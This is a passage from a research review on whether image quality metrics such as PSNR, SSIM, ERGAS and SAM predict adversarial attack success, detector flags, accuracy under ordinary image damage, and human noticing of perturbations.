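Attack success can also be at its ceiling on networks trained properly for their task. In Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the ordinary ResNet50 had lost nearly all its accuracy at a budget of 3/255, while most of the adversarially trained network's losses came at larger budgets. An experiment using only budgets of 3/255 and above would therefore show a strong relation between PSNR and accuracy for the adversarially trained network and almost none for the ordinary one.

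When nearly every adversarial image fools the network, a graph of success against SSIM also shows almost nothing about whether image quality affects success. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) plots success against SSIM for several attacks on MNIST digits. At a minimum SSIM of 0.8, the best three attacks succeed more than 80% of the time. But almost every image from these three attacks fooled the network, so according to the paper, their success rate at a given minimum SSIM is approximately the share of images that reach it.

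### Predicting detection from twelve metrics

Correlating attack success with one metric at a time might miss a relation that appears only when several metrics are combined. The two experiments by Puccetti and colleagues test this with sets of metrics that include ERGAS and SAM. The 2023 experiment predicts whether a detector flags an image, not whether the classifier mislabels it.

Puccetti and colleagues ran ten attacks in 222 configurations on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10. They kept only the 18,062 attacked images that fooled the classifier. The attack success rate in this collection is therefore 100% by construction, so the collection can't be used to measure any relation between quality and success.

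The study computed four L-norms and eight quality metrics for each image. It then ran two detectors designed to recognise attacked images without access to the original. MagNet reconstructs the image with a network trained on normal images and flags it if the reconstruction differs too much from the input. Feature Squeezing simplifies the image, for example by reducing its colours, and flags it if the classifier's output changes too much.

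A random forest trained on two-thirds of the images predicted the detectors' answers for the rest:

| Metrics given to the forest | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Feature Squeezing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 only | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| ERGAS only | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| PSNR-B only | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| All four L-norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight quality metrics | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| All twelve metrics | 93.7% | 94.7% |

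PSNR-B is PSNR with an extra penalty for the blocky patterns that compression leaves. Combining metrics helped more than using the best single metric. ERGAS and SAM were among the four most useful metrics for Feature Squeezing, but not for MagNet.

These accuracies would probably be lower on new photographs. The 18,062 images are versions of fewer than 100 originals, so each original appears roughly 200 times. A random split would put near-copies of the test images in the training set, often the same photograph under the same attack with slightly different settings.

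Puccetti and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they left one attack out of the training set and then tested the forest on that attack alone:

| Attack left out of training | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Feature Squeezing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Elastic net | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| PGD | 94.8% | 75.6% |
| DeepFool | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| FGSM | 64.0% | 68.2% |
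| Carlini-Wagner | 40.4% | 31.9% |

The forest was wrong more than half the time on Carlini-Wagner images. Puccetti and colleagues infer that this attack perturbs images differently from the others. Their paper shows a Carlini-Wagner image and one from the elastic net attack, a related method that also penalises the L1 norm. The two have the same L2 of 33.87 and nearly the same L1 and L∞, but both detectors flagged only the Carlini-Wagner image.

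The forest's high accuracies on elastic net images are close to what always predicting "not flagged" would achieve. In the 2024 experiment, which used mostly the same attacks, MagNet flagged only 10% of these images and Feature Squeezing only 2%, so that rule would be right for about 90% and 98% of them. It would be right for only 27% and 22% of the Carlini-Wagner images, but the forest's accuracy there was not much higher. For HopSkipJump, the forest predicted MagNet's output clearly better than the rule would, with 94% accuracy against about 77%. The perfect results for BIM are odd, since the forest made some errors even on attacks it had trained on.

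The 2024 experiment used a stricter measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. Puccetti and colleagues trained a separate model on each attack and tested it on the others. For their original classifier, the only high values were between HopSkipJump and the Boundary attack (0.64 and 0.70), two methods that move along the decision boundary in similar ways. A model trained on BIM scored 0.12 on FGSM, but 0.60 when they repeated the experiment with a ResNet50. So the usefulness of the metrics for detection depends on the classifier as well as on the attack.

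### Predicting success from twelve metrics

The second part of the 2024 experiment tested whether the twelve metrics predict an attack's success against the classifier, which the 2023 experiment could not test. Puccetti and colleagues used XGBoost, which, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. They again trained on one attack and tested on another.

They compared predicted with actual success rates by cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. When success rates are high, even poor predictions can have a very small cosine distance. Suppose four groups of images have success rates of 90%, 100%, 100% and 90%, and a model predicts 100% for all of them. The predictions don't show which groups are harder to attack, but the cosine distance is only 0.001.

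PGD, elastic net and NewtonFool (which lowers the classifier's confidence in the original class step by step) succeeded every time. A model trained on one of these attacks has only successes in its training data, so it can learn only to predict success. The results support this, because the three models have identical distances, to three decimals, on every attack that all three were tested on. Puccetti and colleagues set PGD's results aside as meaningless for this reason, but the same problem affects elastic net and NewtonFool.

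The useless models still provide a baseline, since another model has learned something useful only if its distance is lower than theirs. These are the results for the original classifier:

| Tested on | Trained on PGD (always predicts success) | Trained on BIM | Trained on FGSM | Trained on Boundary attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.059 | 0.002 | – | 0.060 |
| BIM | 0.026 | – | 0.002 | 0.029 |
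| DeepFool | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Elastic net | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.084 | 0.000 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| Boundary attack | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.131 | – |

Most of the low distances in the full results are no better than the baseline. FGSM and BIM are the clear exceptions, and each predicts the other's success very well. Both models do much worse than the baseline on the other four attacks in the table.

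The likely reason is that small changes often fail in some attacks and almost always succeed in others. Puccetti and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM with budgets as small as 0.001 of the pixel range, at which the attacks often failed. A model trained to predict the success of either attack can learn that tiny changes fail and larger ones succeed. The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump, however, search for small changes that work and almost always find them, so a model that predicts failure for small changes is wrong about nearly all of them.

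Two sample images in the paper show how poorly the metrics can predict attack success. A HopSkipJump image with an L2 of 0.21, which corresponds to a PSNR of 48 dB, fooled the classifier. A universal perturbation, one pattern meant to work on many pictures, had an L2 of 1.44 (32 dB) and failed. ERGAS and SAM were also three to four times worse for the failed attack.

On the ResNet50, models trained on BIM again predicted the success of FGSM well, and vice versa, but both again did badly on the Boundary attack, HopSkipJump and elastic net. The experiment is fairly good evidence that quality metrics can predict success within a family of similar attacks, and that the prediction can fail badly outside it. Because the models used all twelve metrics at once, the experiment doesn't show how much ERGAS or SAM contributed.

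### Satellite and hyperspectral images

Satellite image classifiers are a natural place to test ERGAS and SAM, but recent attack studies in this area mostly describe perturbations by their budget or L-norms. Their results still show how closely accuracy follows perturbation size.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) gives accuracies for five networks on a hyperspectral image of the University of Pavia. A hyperspectral image records many narrow wavelength bands, and the classifier labels small areas of the scene by what covers the ground. SS-FGSM and SIA-FGSM are variants of FGSM. Two of the five networks had these accuracies:

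| Attack | VGG-11, budget 0.01 | VGG-11, budget 0.03 | ResNet-18, budget 0.01 | ResNet-18, budget 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| FGSM | 66.6% | 59.6% | 92.3% | 69.2% |
| SS-FGSM | 53.9% | 39.8% | 92.9% | 68.7% |
| SIA-FGSM | 28.0% | 6.7% | 80.5% | 40.5% |

All three attacks reduced accuracy more at the larger budget on all five networks. Over the 30 combinations of attack, network and budget, the Pearson correlation between budget and accuracy is −0.57. This is much stronger than any correlation Curl and colleagues found, probably because these networks had learned their task and the attacks left room for accuracy to vary. Even so, budget accounts for only about a third of the variation in accuracy. SIA-FGSM at the small budget reduced VGG-11's accuracy more than FGSM did at three times that budget.

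*Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) scaled the perturbations from several methods to the same size (L2 norm) before testing them on the network VGG16. Its own method generally had a higher success rate than the others.

In another case, size and harm were related in the opposite direction to the expected one. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) compares four attacks that make a classifier miss tumour tissue. Against SSRN, one of the networks tested, they had these effects:

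| Attack | L2 | Tumour tissue labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The paper's own attack | 8.1 | 4.7% |
| SS-FGSM | 11.5 | 11.9% |
| MfcaNet | 12.5 | 14.8% |
| SSA | 14.1 | 21.9% |

The Spearman correlation between L2 and accuracy is +1, so the larger the change, the less harm it did. Against HybridSN, a second network, the correlation is +0.2. Four attacks are weak evidence of a general pattern, and researchers who introduce an attack have reason to present comparisons in which it changes the image less and does more harm. But pooled results from such papers will tend to include cases like this, where larger changes do less harm.

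The choice of accuracy measure also matters. Accuracy on tumour tissue ranged from 4.7% to 21.9%, but accuracy over the whole image stayed at 96.6% under all four attacks on SSRN, because the classifier still labelled other tissue types and the background correctly. Overall accuracy therefore had almost no variation for quality scores to predict.

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) blends satellite photographs with artificial fog, using 60% fog and 40% original image. Most of the eight networks tested kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy under random fog of this density. The attack then adjusts the fog in 20 small steps to mislead the network, smoothing it after each step so that it still looks natural. The adjusted fog fooled the networks on 96.8% of the images in one dataset and 99.96% in the other, excluding images they misclassified without fog.

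The settings limit how much the adjustment can change the picture. Each step moves the fog pattern by at most 1 level on the 0–255 scale, and the mixing roughly halves this. Apart from the effect of the smoothing, no pixel can end up more than about 10 levels from its value under ordinary fog. The fog itself changes the picture far more. If it changes a typical pixel by 46 levels, the PSNR is about 15 dB, and a 10-level adjustment unrelated to the fog would lower that by only about 0.2 dB. The harmless fog and the fog that defeats the classifier would then have nearly the same PSNR, and both scores would be very poor.

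In the same experiments, FGSM succeeded on 44% of images against ResNet50 and 91% against AlexNet in the first dataset. FGSM's PSNR depends almost entirely on its perturbation budget, so one would not have been able to tell from PSNR which network was more vulnerable.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) uses spectral angles to measure how distinct the classes are from one another. It averages the spectrum of each class and measures the angles between these averages. Attacks tended to narrow the angles, which made the classes harder to tell apart. Computing the averages requires the correct labels. SAM as a quality metric instead measures how far each pixel's spectrum has moved from the original, whether or not it moved towards another class.

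## Do the scores predict accuracy when the damage is not adversarial?

Quality scores predict accuracy better when the damage comes from noise, blur or compression than when an attacker computes it. The predictions are best when a test uses one kind of damage, varies its severity widely and averages over many images. When a test mixes kinds of damage or evaluates images one by one, PSNR and SSIM correlate only moderately or weakly with accuracy.

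### Why ordinary damage should be easier to predict

Sensor noise does not depend on the classifier, so its effects on the output mostly cancel. Noise therefore has to be fairly strong to cause many errors, and strong noise also lowers the quality scores. Blur and compression aren't random, but they remove more detail as they get stronger. More severe damage therefore lowers both the scores and accuracy, since no attacker is choosing changes that reduce accuracy while keeping the scores high.

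Different classifiers also tend to fail on the same damaged images. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, tested this by randomly splitting 40 image classifiers of many designs into groups of about 32 and 8. For each damaged image, they calculated the share of each group that labelled it correctly, giving better classifiers more weight. The two groups' shares had an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 over 100 such splits. Some of this agreement must come from photographs that are hard to classify even when undamaged, but the correlation was still 0.87 for the share of classifiers that gave the damaged image the same label as the original, whether or not that label was right. Two single classifiers would agree less closely than two groups do, but ordinary damage still has a fairly stable effect across classifiers, which a metric could in principle predict.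 An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, can fool one network and barely affect a retrained copy of it.

Research on ordinary damage is about as old as the current interest in attacks. In 2016, Dodge and Karam tested four ImageNet networks on pictures with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two types of compression. Blur and noise did the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage at five severities each. Their results indicated that newer network designs had brought only limited gains in robustness.

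### Compressed pictures from driving cameras

The highest correlations come from *Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection*, a study of object detection for assisted and automated driving. An object detector finds and labels the objects in a picture. The study compressed camera images at increasing levels and compared 17 quality metrics with the detectors' average precision, which is high when a detector finds many of the objects and raises few false alarms.

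Several metrics had correlations above 0.7 with average precision. The correlation was above 0.9 for IW-SSIM, a version of SSIM that gives more weight to patches with more information, and for DSS, which compares the images' frequency components. BRISQUE, which rates an image without the original, had the highest correlation, above 0.97. The researchers had retrained it on compressed images, so the result may not hold for images degraded by fog or a dirty lens.

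The design of the study favours high correlations. Compression was the only kind of damage, and its severity increased steadily. Average precision also summarises results over many objects, normally from many images, which evens out the differences between pictures. An invented example shows how much averaging matters:

| Compression (invented data) | PSNR | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very light | 40 dB | 95% |
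| Light | 36 dB | 90% |
| Medium | 32 dB | 80% |
| Heavy | 28 dB | 65% |
| Very heavy | 24 dB | 45% |

Across the five rows, the Pearson correlation between PSNR and accuracy is 0.97. If each row represented 100 images with the same PSNR, each classified either correctly or incorrectly, the correlation across all 500 images would be only 0.41. PSNR would therefore be a good guide for an engineer choosing a compression setting for a fleet of cars, but it would not reliably show whether a particular image from one of those cars had been classified correctly.

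In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) made ten altered versions of each of 2,126 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. Five came from JPEG compression at different settings and three from a neural network that compresses images. The other two were computer renderings of the same scene, of the kind developers use to test driving software.

They ran the detector YOLO11m and the segmentation network Mask2Former, which assigns a class to every pixel, on the originals and the altered versions. They then measured how well each network's output on an altered picture matched its output on the original, so an error that appeared in both counted as a match. The table gives the correlations with three measures of that match. LPIPS, which compares two images by their responses inside a neural network, is lower for closer images, so its correlations should be negative:

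| Metric | Detection, all objects | Detection, small objects | Segmentation, overlap of regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSNR | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| SSIM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| LPIPS | −0.74 | −0.55 | −0.87 |

PSNR accounts for about a third of the variation in detection, and LPIPS for a little over half. The difference between PSNR and SSIM is too small to matter. Mean squared error contains the same information as PSNR, but its correlation with detection was −0.54, so putting the error on a logarithmic scale changed the size of the coefficient as much as switching from PSNR to SSIM did.

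PSNR may have predicted accuracy less well because the images were renderings. A rendered street never matches the photograph pixel for pixel, so it gets a poor PSNR even if the detector finds the same cars in both.

### Ten kinds of damage on half the picture or all of it

Wang, Zhang and Lin built a much larger collection to study how ordinary damage affects current networks. For classification, they made 250 damaged versions of each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They used ten kinds of damage, each at five severities: reduced contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, three types of blur, fog, snow, darkness, and random noise like that of a camera sensor. In some versions the damage was uniform, and in others it was heavier on the main object or on the background.

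These are the Spearman correlations with the responses of the 40 classifiers, with signs set so that a positive value means better quality went with better performance:

| Metric | Share of classifiers that were correct | Share that kept their original label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSNR | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| SSIM | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| LPIPS | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| DISTS | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| RA-MIQA | 0.66 | 0.77 |

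Like LPIPS, DISTS compares images using a neural network's internal features, but it is more tolerant of changes in texture. RA-MIQA is a network that Wang, Zhang and Lin trained to predict the classifiers' responses from the damaged picture alone and tested on photographs outside its training data. RA-MIQA did much better than PSNR and SSIM without using the original, so unpredictable classifiers cannot explain those two metrics' weak results.

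Every metric was better at predicting label changes than at predicting accuracy. Accuracy also depends on whether the classifier could recognise the original photograph, which the metrics can't measure because they only compare the damaged image with the original.

The correlations also depended heavily on where the damage was. PSNR's correlation with a score that combines both outcomes was 0.38 when the damage was uniform, 0.30 when it was heavier on the object, and 0.13 when it was heavier on the background. The figures for SSIM were 0.46, 0.39 and 0.17. Performance fell faster with damage to the object than with damage to the background, but PSNR gives errors the same weight everywhere in the image.

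The same problem arises with sensor faults. Suppose a dead block in the sensor, or a spot of dirt on the lens, blacks out 2% of a picture in which every pixel has a value of about 120. The PSNR is 23.5 dB whether the black spot covers a patch of road or the only pedestrian.

SSIM can be misleading in both directions. One uniformly damaged photograph had an SSIM of only 0.32, yet about 98% of the classifiers, by weight, labelled it correctly. Another picture, with damage concentrated on the objects, had an SSIM of 0.81, but the object detectors scored 0.05 out of 1 on it.

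The scores predicted performance better for object detection than for classification. Under uniform damage, the correlations with the performance of 20 detectors were 0.52 for PSNR, 0.62 for SSIM and 0.73 for LPIPS. Steinhauser and colleagues found very similar figures for detection, although they used different images and kinds of damage, and only one detector. Wang, Zhang and Lin suggest that detectors respond more evenly to increasing damage because they depend on fine detail. A classifier gives one label for the whole picture, which may stay the same through a lot of damage and then suddenly change.

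The effect of mild damage on accuracy was the hardest to predict, even for networks trained to predict it. Most adversarial perturbations are also small changes with high scores, so results from ordinary damage are of limited use for understanding attacks. Most of the correlation between scores and accuracy comes from severe damage, which attackers don't need to cause.

### Equal PSNR, unequal harm

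Ding, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ML-CLIPSim*, tested whether ordinary damage does the same harm when PSNR is the same. They made 66 damaged versions of each of 2,000 photographs, using compression, resizing, blur, noise and colour changes. They then paired versions of the same photograph if their PSNRs were within 0.5 dB of each other, which gave 327,241 pairs.

Seven networks for classification, detection and segmentation "voted" on each pair. A network's vote went to the version that changed its output less. If PSNR captured everything that matters, the votes would be close to random. Instead, the networks' preferences had substantial positive correlations with one another, and other metrics predicted them fairly well:

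| Metric | Spearman correlation with the votes |
| --- | --- |
| PSNR | 0.03 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.67 |
| LPIPS | 0.71 |
| ML-CLIPSim | 0.79 |

The result for PSNR follows from the study's design, because the two images in each pair have nearly the same PSNR. MS-SSIM applies SSIM to the image at several sizes. ML-CLIPSim, the paper's own metric, compares how the CLIP network represents the images in its early, middle and late layers, and learns from the votes how much weight to give each. Its score is probably slightly too high, because Ding and colleagues split the pairs at random, so versions of the same photograph appeared in both the training and the test data.

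They also tested the metrics on the Machine Preference Database, which Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Image Quality Assessment: From Human to Machine Preference*. It contains about 30,000 pairs of original and distorted images, rated by how machine-vision models perform on them. For natural photographs, the Spearman correlations were 0.35 for PSNR, 0.57 for MS-SSIM, 0.82 for DISTS and 0.83 for ML-CLIPSim. The correlation for PSNR fell to 0.25 among mildly distorted images and 0.18 among severely distorted ones, because severity varies less within each group.

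Li and colleagues conclude that current metrics, designed around human vision, cannot accurately describe machine preferences. That seems right for PSNR but too strong for DISTS, at least on their own natural photographs. DISTS did far worse on the ImageNet collection of Wang, Zhang and Lin, where its correlation with accuracy was 0.33. That collection was probably harder because the damage varied by region and each outcome was either right or wrong. The correlation for DISTS, or any other metric, therefore depends on the test set as much as on the metric.

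Feng and Cai (2020), in *Towards Robust Classification with Image Quality Assessment*, examined which kinds of damage harm classification more than the quality of the pictures suggests. They tested the network ResNet-152 on 3,000 pictures with many kinds of distortion, which human viewers had already rated. They measured how close the new label was in meaning to the label for the original, with 1 for the same label. A catamaran and a trimaran, for example, have a similarity of 0.92.

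Under a uniform shift in brightness and some types of noise, similarity stayed near 0.9 while the viewers' ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under changes in colour saturation and damage to local blocks, similarity fell as low as 0.3, although the ratings varied less. The distorted pictures all came from the same originals, so differences between photographs cannot explain the pattern.

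The saturation result suggests that SAM could be useful, because it should detect changes in saturation that an SSIM calculated on brightness mostly misses. But SAM would miss uniform darkening. ERGAS would detect the darkening, but it would have the same difficulty as PSNR with objects and backgrounds. Steinhauser and colleagues, Wang, Zhang and Lin, and Ding and colleagues tested neither SAM nor ERGAS, so we can only infer the value of these metrics under ordinary damage from their formulas.

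### Attacks and ordinary damage at similar quality

Most studies examine either attacks or ordinary damage, but *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) plots both against the same quality scores.

These detectors decide whether a picture is a photograph or was made by an image generator. Many generators contain an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds pictures from its own generator more accurately than photographs, so the detectors treat a small rebuilding error as a sign that a picture is generated. An attacker who wants to pass off a generated picture as real has to make it harder to rebuild. One of the paper's two attacks changes the picture to move its code as far as possible, and the other increases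 the rebuilding error directly.

Demchenko and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen photograph. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The comparison used pictures from the generator Midjourney and the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2. At a budget of 3/255, which keeps PSNR at 38.6 dB or above, both attacks brought AUROC below 0.5 while SSIM was still about 0.96.

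At a given LPIPS, the attacks generally lowered AUROC more than JPEG compression, blur or noise did, as one would expect if the direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. An AUROC below 0.5 also points to a deliberate direction, because damage that only erased the differences between generated and real pictures would leave the detector guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The attacks made generated pictures look more real to the detector than photographs did.

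LPIPS did not measure harm consistently, even between the two attacks. At a budget of 3/255, the attacks had similar SSIM and did similar damage to the detector, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for the attack on the code and 0.38 for the attack on the reconstruction error. JPEG compression also had fairly good LPIPS values despite obvious artefacts, so the comparison at equal LPIPS depends partly on how sensitive LPIPS is to each kind of damage.

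In another test, Demchenko and colleagues compressed or blurred the attacked pictures. Light JPEG compression slightly improved the detectors' performance because it disrupted the perturbation, but heavier compression reduced it. Compression normally adds errors of its own, so it can make a picture less like the original but easier to classify correctly.

The experiment used only 300 generated images and 100 photographs, and compared quality scores for only some of them. Its detectors also apply a threshold to a reconstruction error instead of learning classes from examples, so the gap between attacks and ordinary damage could be larger or smaller for an ordinary image classifier.

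## Do the scores show whether a person would notice the perturbation?

PSNR and SSIM track human judgement closely when attacks spread noise over the whole picture and the perturbations tested range from invisible to ugly. They are much less reliable for finding when a person first notices a change, because that depends on the change's location and pattern.

### Ratings from imperceptible to very annoying

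In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected ratings of 360 adversarial images. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 × 299 pixels and attacked the network Inception v3 with six methods, each at five settings: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and MIM (a version of BIM that carries momentum between steps). Eighteen people viewed every image beside its original, from about seven picture heights away, and graded the difference from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). An image's mean opinion score is the average of its grades.

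Fezza and colleagues correlated the mean opinion scores with 15 full-reference metrics and three L-norms. The table gives the sizes of six of these correlations. The MAD ("most apparent distortion") metric uses one method for barely visible distortions and another for obvious ones.

| Measure | Spearman | Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
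| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

PSNR did slightly better than SSIM, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found for compressed photographs. This is probably because the six attacks produce similar distortions. All six follow the gradient and tend to cover the picture with fine noise. Very different kinds of damage can have the same PSNR, but this matters little in a test with mostly one kind. The gap of 0.019 is also small for a test with 12 photographs.

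Fezza and colleagues conclude that L-norms are unsuitable for measuring visible change and that quality metrics are a good alternative. This is right for L∞, which doesn't measure how much of the picture changed. But L2 ties with PSNR for second place among all 18 measures by Spearman correlation. The two must tie when all the images are the same size, because PSNR then always falls as L2 rises.

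The design also made high correlations easy to reach, because the amount of noise varied so widely that almost any measure that grows with it would put the images in roughly the right order. FGSM's budget ran from 0.002 to 0.4, a 200-fold increase that lowers PSNR by 46 dB if no pixel reaches the limits of its range. BIM's largest budget was 3, which is more than the full range from black to white.

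PSNR would predict the ratings much less well over a narrower range. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.95 over a wide range, with equal scatter throughout. Among images whose PSNR varies only a quarter as much, the correlation falls to about 0.61. Papers on attacks usually compare images within a narrow range, where the perturbations are nearly invisible.

### More images and more kinds of attack

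Liu, Zhou and colleagues built a much larger collection in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. They ran 12 attacks on 400 photographs, again against Inception v3. Some attacks change only a few pixels or square blocks, and others use a neural network to generate the perturbation. Liu and colleagues kept the 10,586 images that fooled the classifier and recruited 60 people to rate them, with 15 ratings per image.

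The usual five grades put all invisible perturbations into a single class, so Liu and colleagues extended the scale. Viewers looked at the original and the changed image for five seconds. Those who noticed a difference gave a score below 80 according to how annoying it was. The others opened a grey map of the differences and magnified it 5, 10, 15 and finally 20 times. The score was 80 if the perturbation appeared at the first magnification, and 100 if it never appeared.

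These are the Spearman correlations with the mean opinion scores. The last four rows are for two neural networks, AHIQ and A2SM, that predict ratings:

| Measure | Spearman |
| --- | --- |
| PSNR | 0.885 |
| L2 | 0.885 |
| MAD | 0.868 |
| SSIM | 0.827 |
| L∞ | 0.657 |
| L0 | 0.182 |
| AHIQ, with its original training | 0.457 |
| AHIQ, retrained on this collection | 0.972 |
| A2SM, trained on ordinary distortions | 0.875 |
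| A2SM, trained on this collection | 0.978 |

PSNR again did better than SSIM, but both did worse than they had on Fezza and colleagues' images. L0 fell from 0.915 to 0.182, probably because the new collection includes attacks that change a few pixels so much that people easily notice. PSNR also clearly misranked some images from different attacks. One FGSM image had a PSNR of 28.4 dB and a mean opinion score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from an attack that also shifts parts of the picture had a worse PSNR, 27.4 dB, but a better opinion score, 0.58.

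Liu and colleagues designed A2SM themselves, giving more weight to patches where the perturbation is strong or the original picture has important content. Its high correlation comes more from the training data than from this design, since AHIQ did almost as well after retraining and A2SM did no better than PSNR when trained on ordinary distortions. A2SM was tested on new photographs but with attacks it had already seen in training, so the result doesn't show how well it would judge a new kind of attack. A2SM can also be attacked itself. Small FGSM perturbations raised its scores by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, and Liu and colleagues recommend it only for judging finished images.

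The ratings should be treated with caution for two reasons. Scores of 80 and above measure how visible the change is in a magnified map of pixel differences, not in the picture itself, which probably favors metrics based on pixel error. The rule for removing outliers was also unusually strict. Liu and colleagues discarded every rating outside the 95% confidence interval of an image's mean. With 15 ratings, this interval extends only about half a standard deviation on either side of the mean, so the rule would discard about 61% of ratings if they followed a bell curve. The averages may not have changed much, but each would depend on about six ratings instead of 15.

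Neither group tested ERGAS or SAM, but the formulas for both metrics fit human vision poorly in some cases. SAM does not measure changes in brightness, however obvious. When the blue band is dark, ERGAS weights errors in it heavily, although the eye is less sensitive to blue than to red or green.

### Equal distances, different pictures

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp-norm distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. Slight rotations and shifts show that it is not necessary. In two examples from earlier work, pictures of a dog and a horse look almost the same after such a change, but the L2 distance is at least 15.8, a PSNR of 10.9 dB or less. SSIM has the same weakness, with a value of only 0.36 for the two pictures of the horse.

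To show that a small norm is not sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants. Each person saw 25 small images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw the originals. A second group saw perturbed images that fooled a neural network but were not meant to confuse people. A third saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead both people and the network. The last three columns give the share of labels that people got right:

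| Limit on the change | Images | Originals | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, about 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L2 study by Sharif and colleagues, every perturbed image had a PSNR of 19.3 dB. People labelled 89% of the images correctly when the attack started from images with high SSIM, but 57% when it started from images with low SSIM. SSIM therefore contained information about recognisability that PSNR lacked.

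A high SSIM also doesn't guarantee that a person would not notice the change. Swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph gave a higher SSIM (0.95) than adding noise to the original photograph (0.87).

These studies allowed large perturbations. An L2 limit of 6 is 12 times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, and an L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the common 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller changes might not fool people. They also measured whether people could still name the object, which is a much looser test than whether they noticed a change, since people can recognise a cat in a visibly noisy photograph.

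### The point at which people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, directly measured when people notice a perturbation. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to make a perturbation gradually stronger until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Each photograph was tested with ten kinds of perturbation. Two followed the directions of FGSM and PGD, and Sen and colleagues designed the other eight, such as a rectangle in the middle or scattered dots. They recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks.

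A measure that matched human vision would have the same value at the noticing point for every kind of perturbation. PSNR does not, as the medians for the cat photograph show. The PSNR values here follow from the number of pixel values changed and the size of the change:

| Change to the cat photograph | Change per value when people noticed | PSNR at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 | 46.9 dB |
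| 288 red values around the eyes | 37 | 46.5 dB |
| 288 red values at random places | 62 | 42.0 dB |
| Square of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 | 36.0 dB |

The clearest comparison is between the two changes to 288 red values. At equal strength they have the same L0, L1, L2, L∞ and PSNR, but people noticed the change around the eyes at little more than half the strength at which they noticed the other. L-norms can't explain this difference because they don't depend on where the changed pixels are.

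The PSNR at which people noticed a perturbation also varied between perturbations that cover the whole picture. On the macaw picture, people noticed the PGD perturbation at 42.0 dB. When every pixel value moved the same distance towards mid-grey, they noticed the change only at 29.5 dB.

Statistical tests also rejected SSIM and the distance between the two images' representations inside Inception v3. A later version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, expresses the mismatch as a ratio. For each photograph, it divides the largest distance at which people noticed a change by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. The table gives the range over the three photographs, based on the medians of the people who noticed a change:

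| Measure | Ratio |
| --- | --- |
| L3 | 11 to 18 |
| L∞ | 14 |
| L2 | 90 to 143 |
| Distance (L2) inside Inception v3 | 381 to 683 |
| 1 − SSIM | 11,786 to 56,933 |

L3 replaces the squares and square root in L2 with cubes and a cube root, which gives large changes more weight. The ratio for L2 corresponds to a spread of 39 to 43 dB in PSNR.

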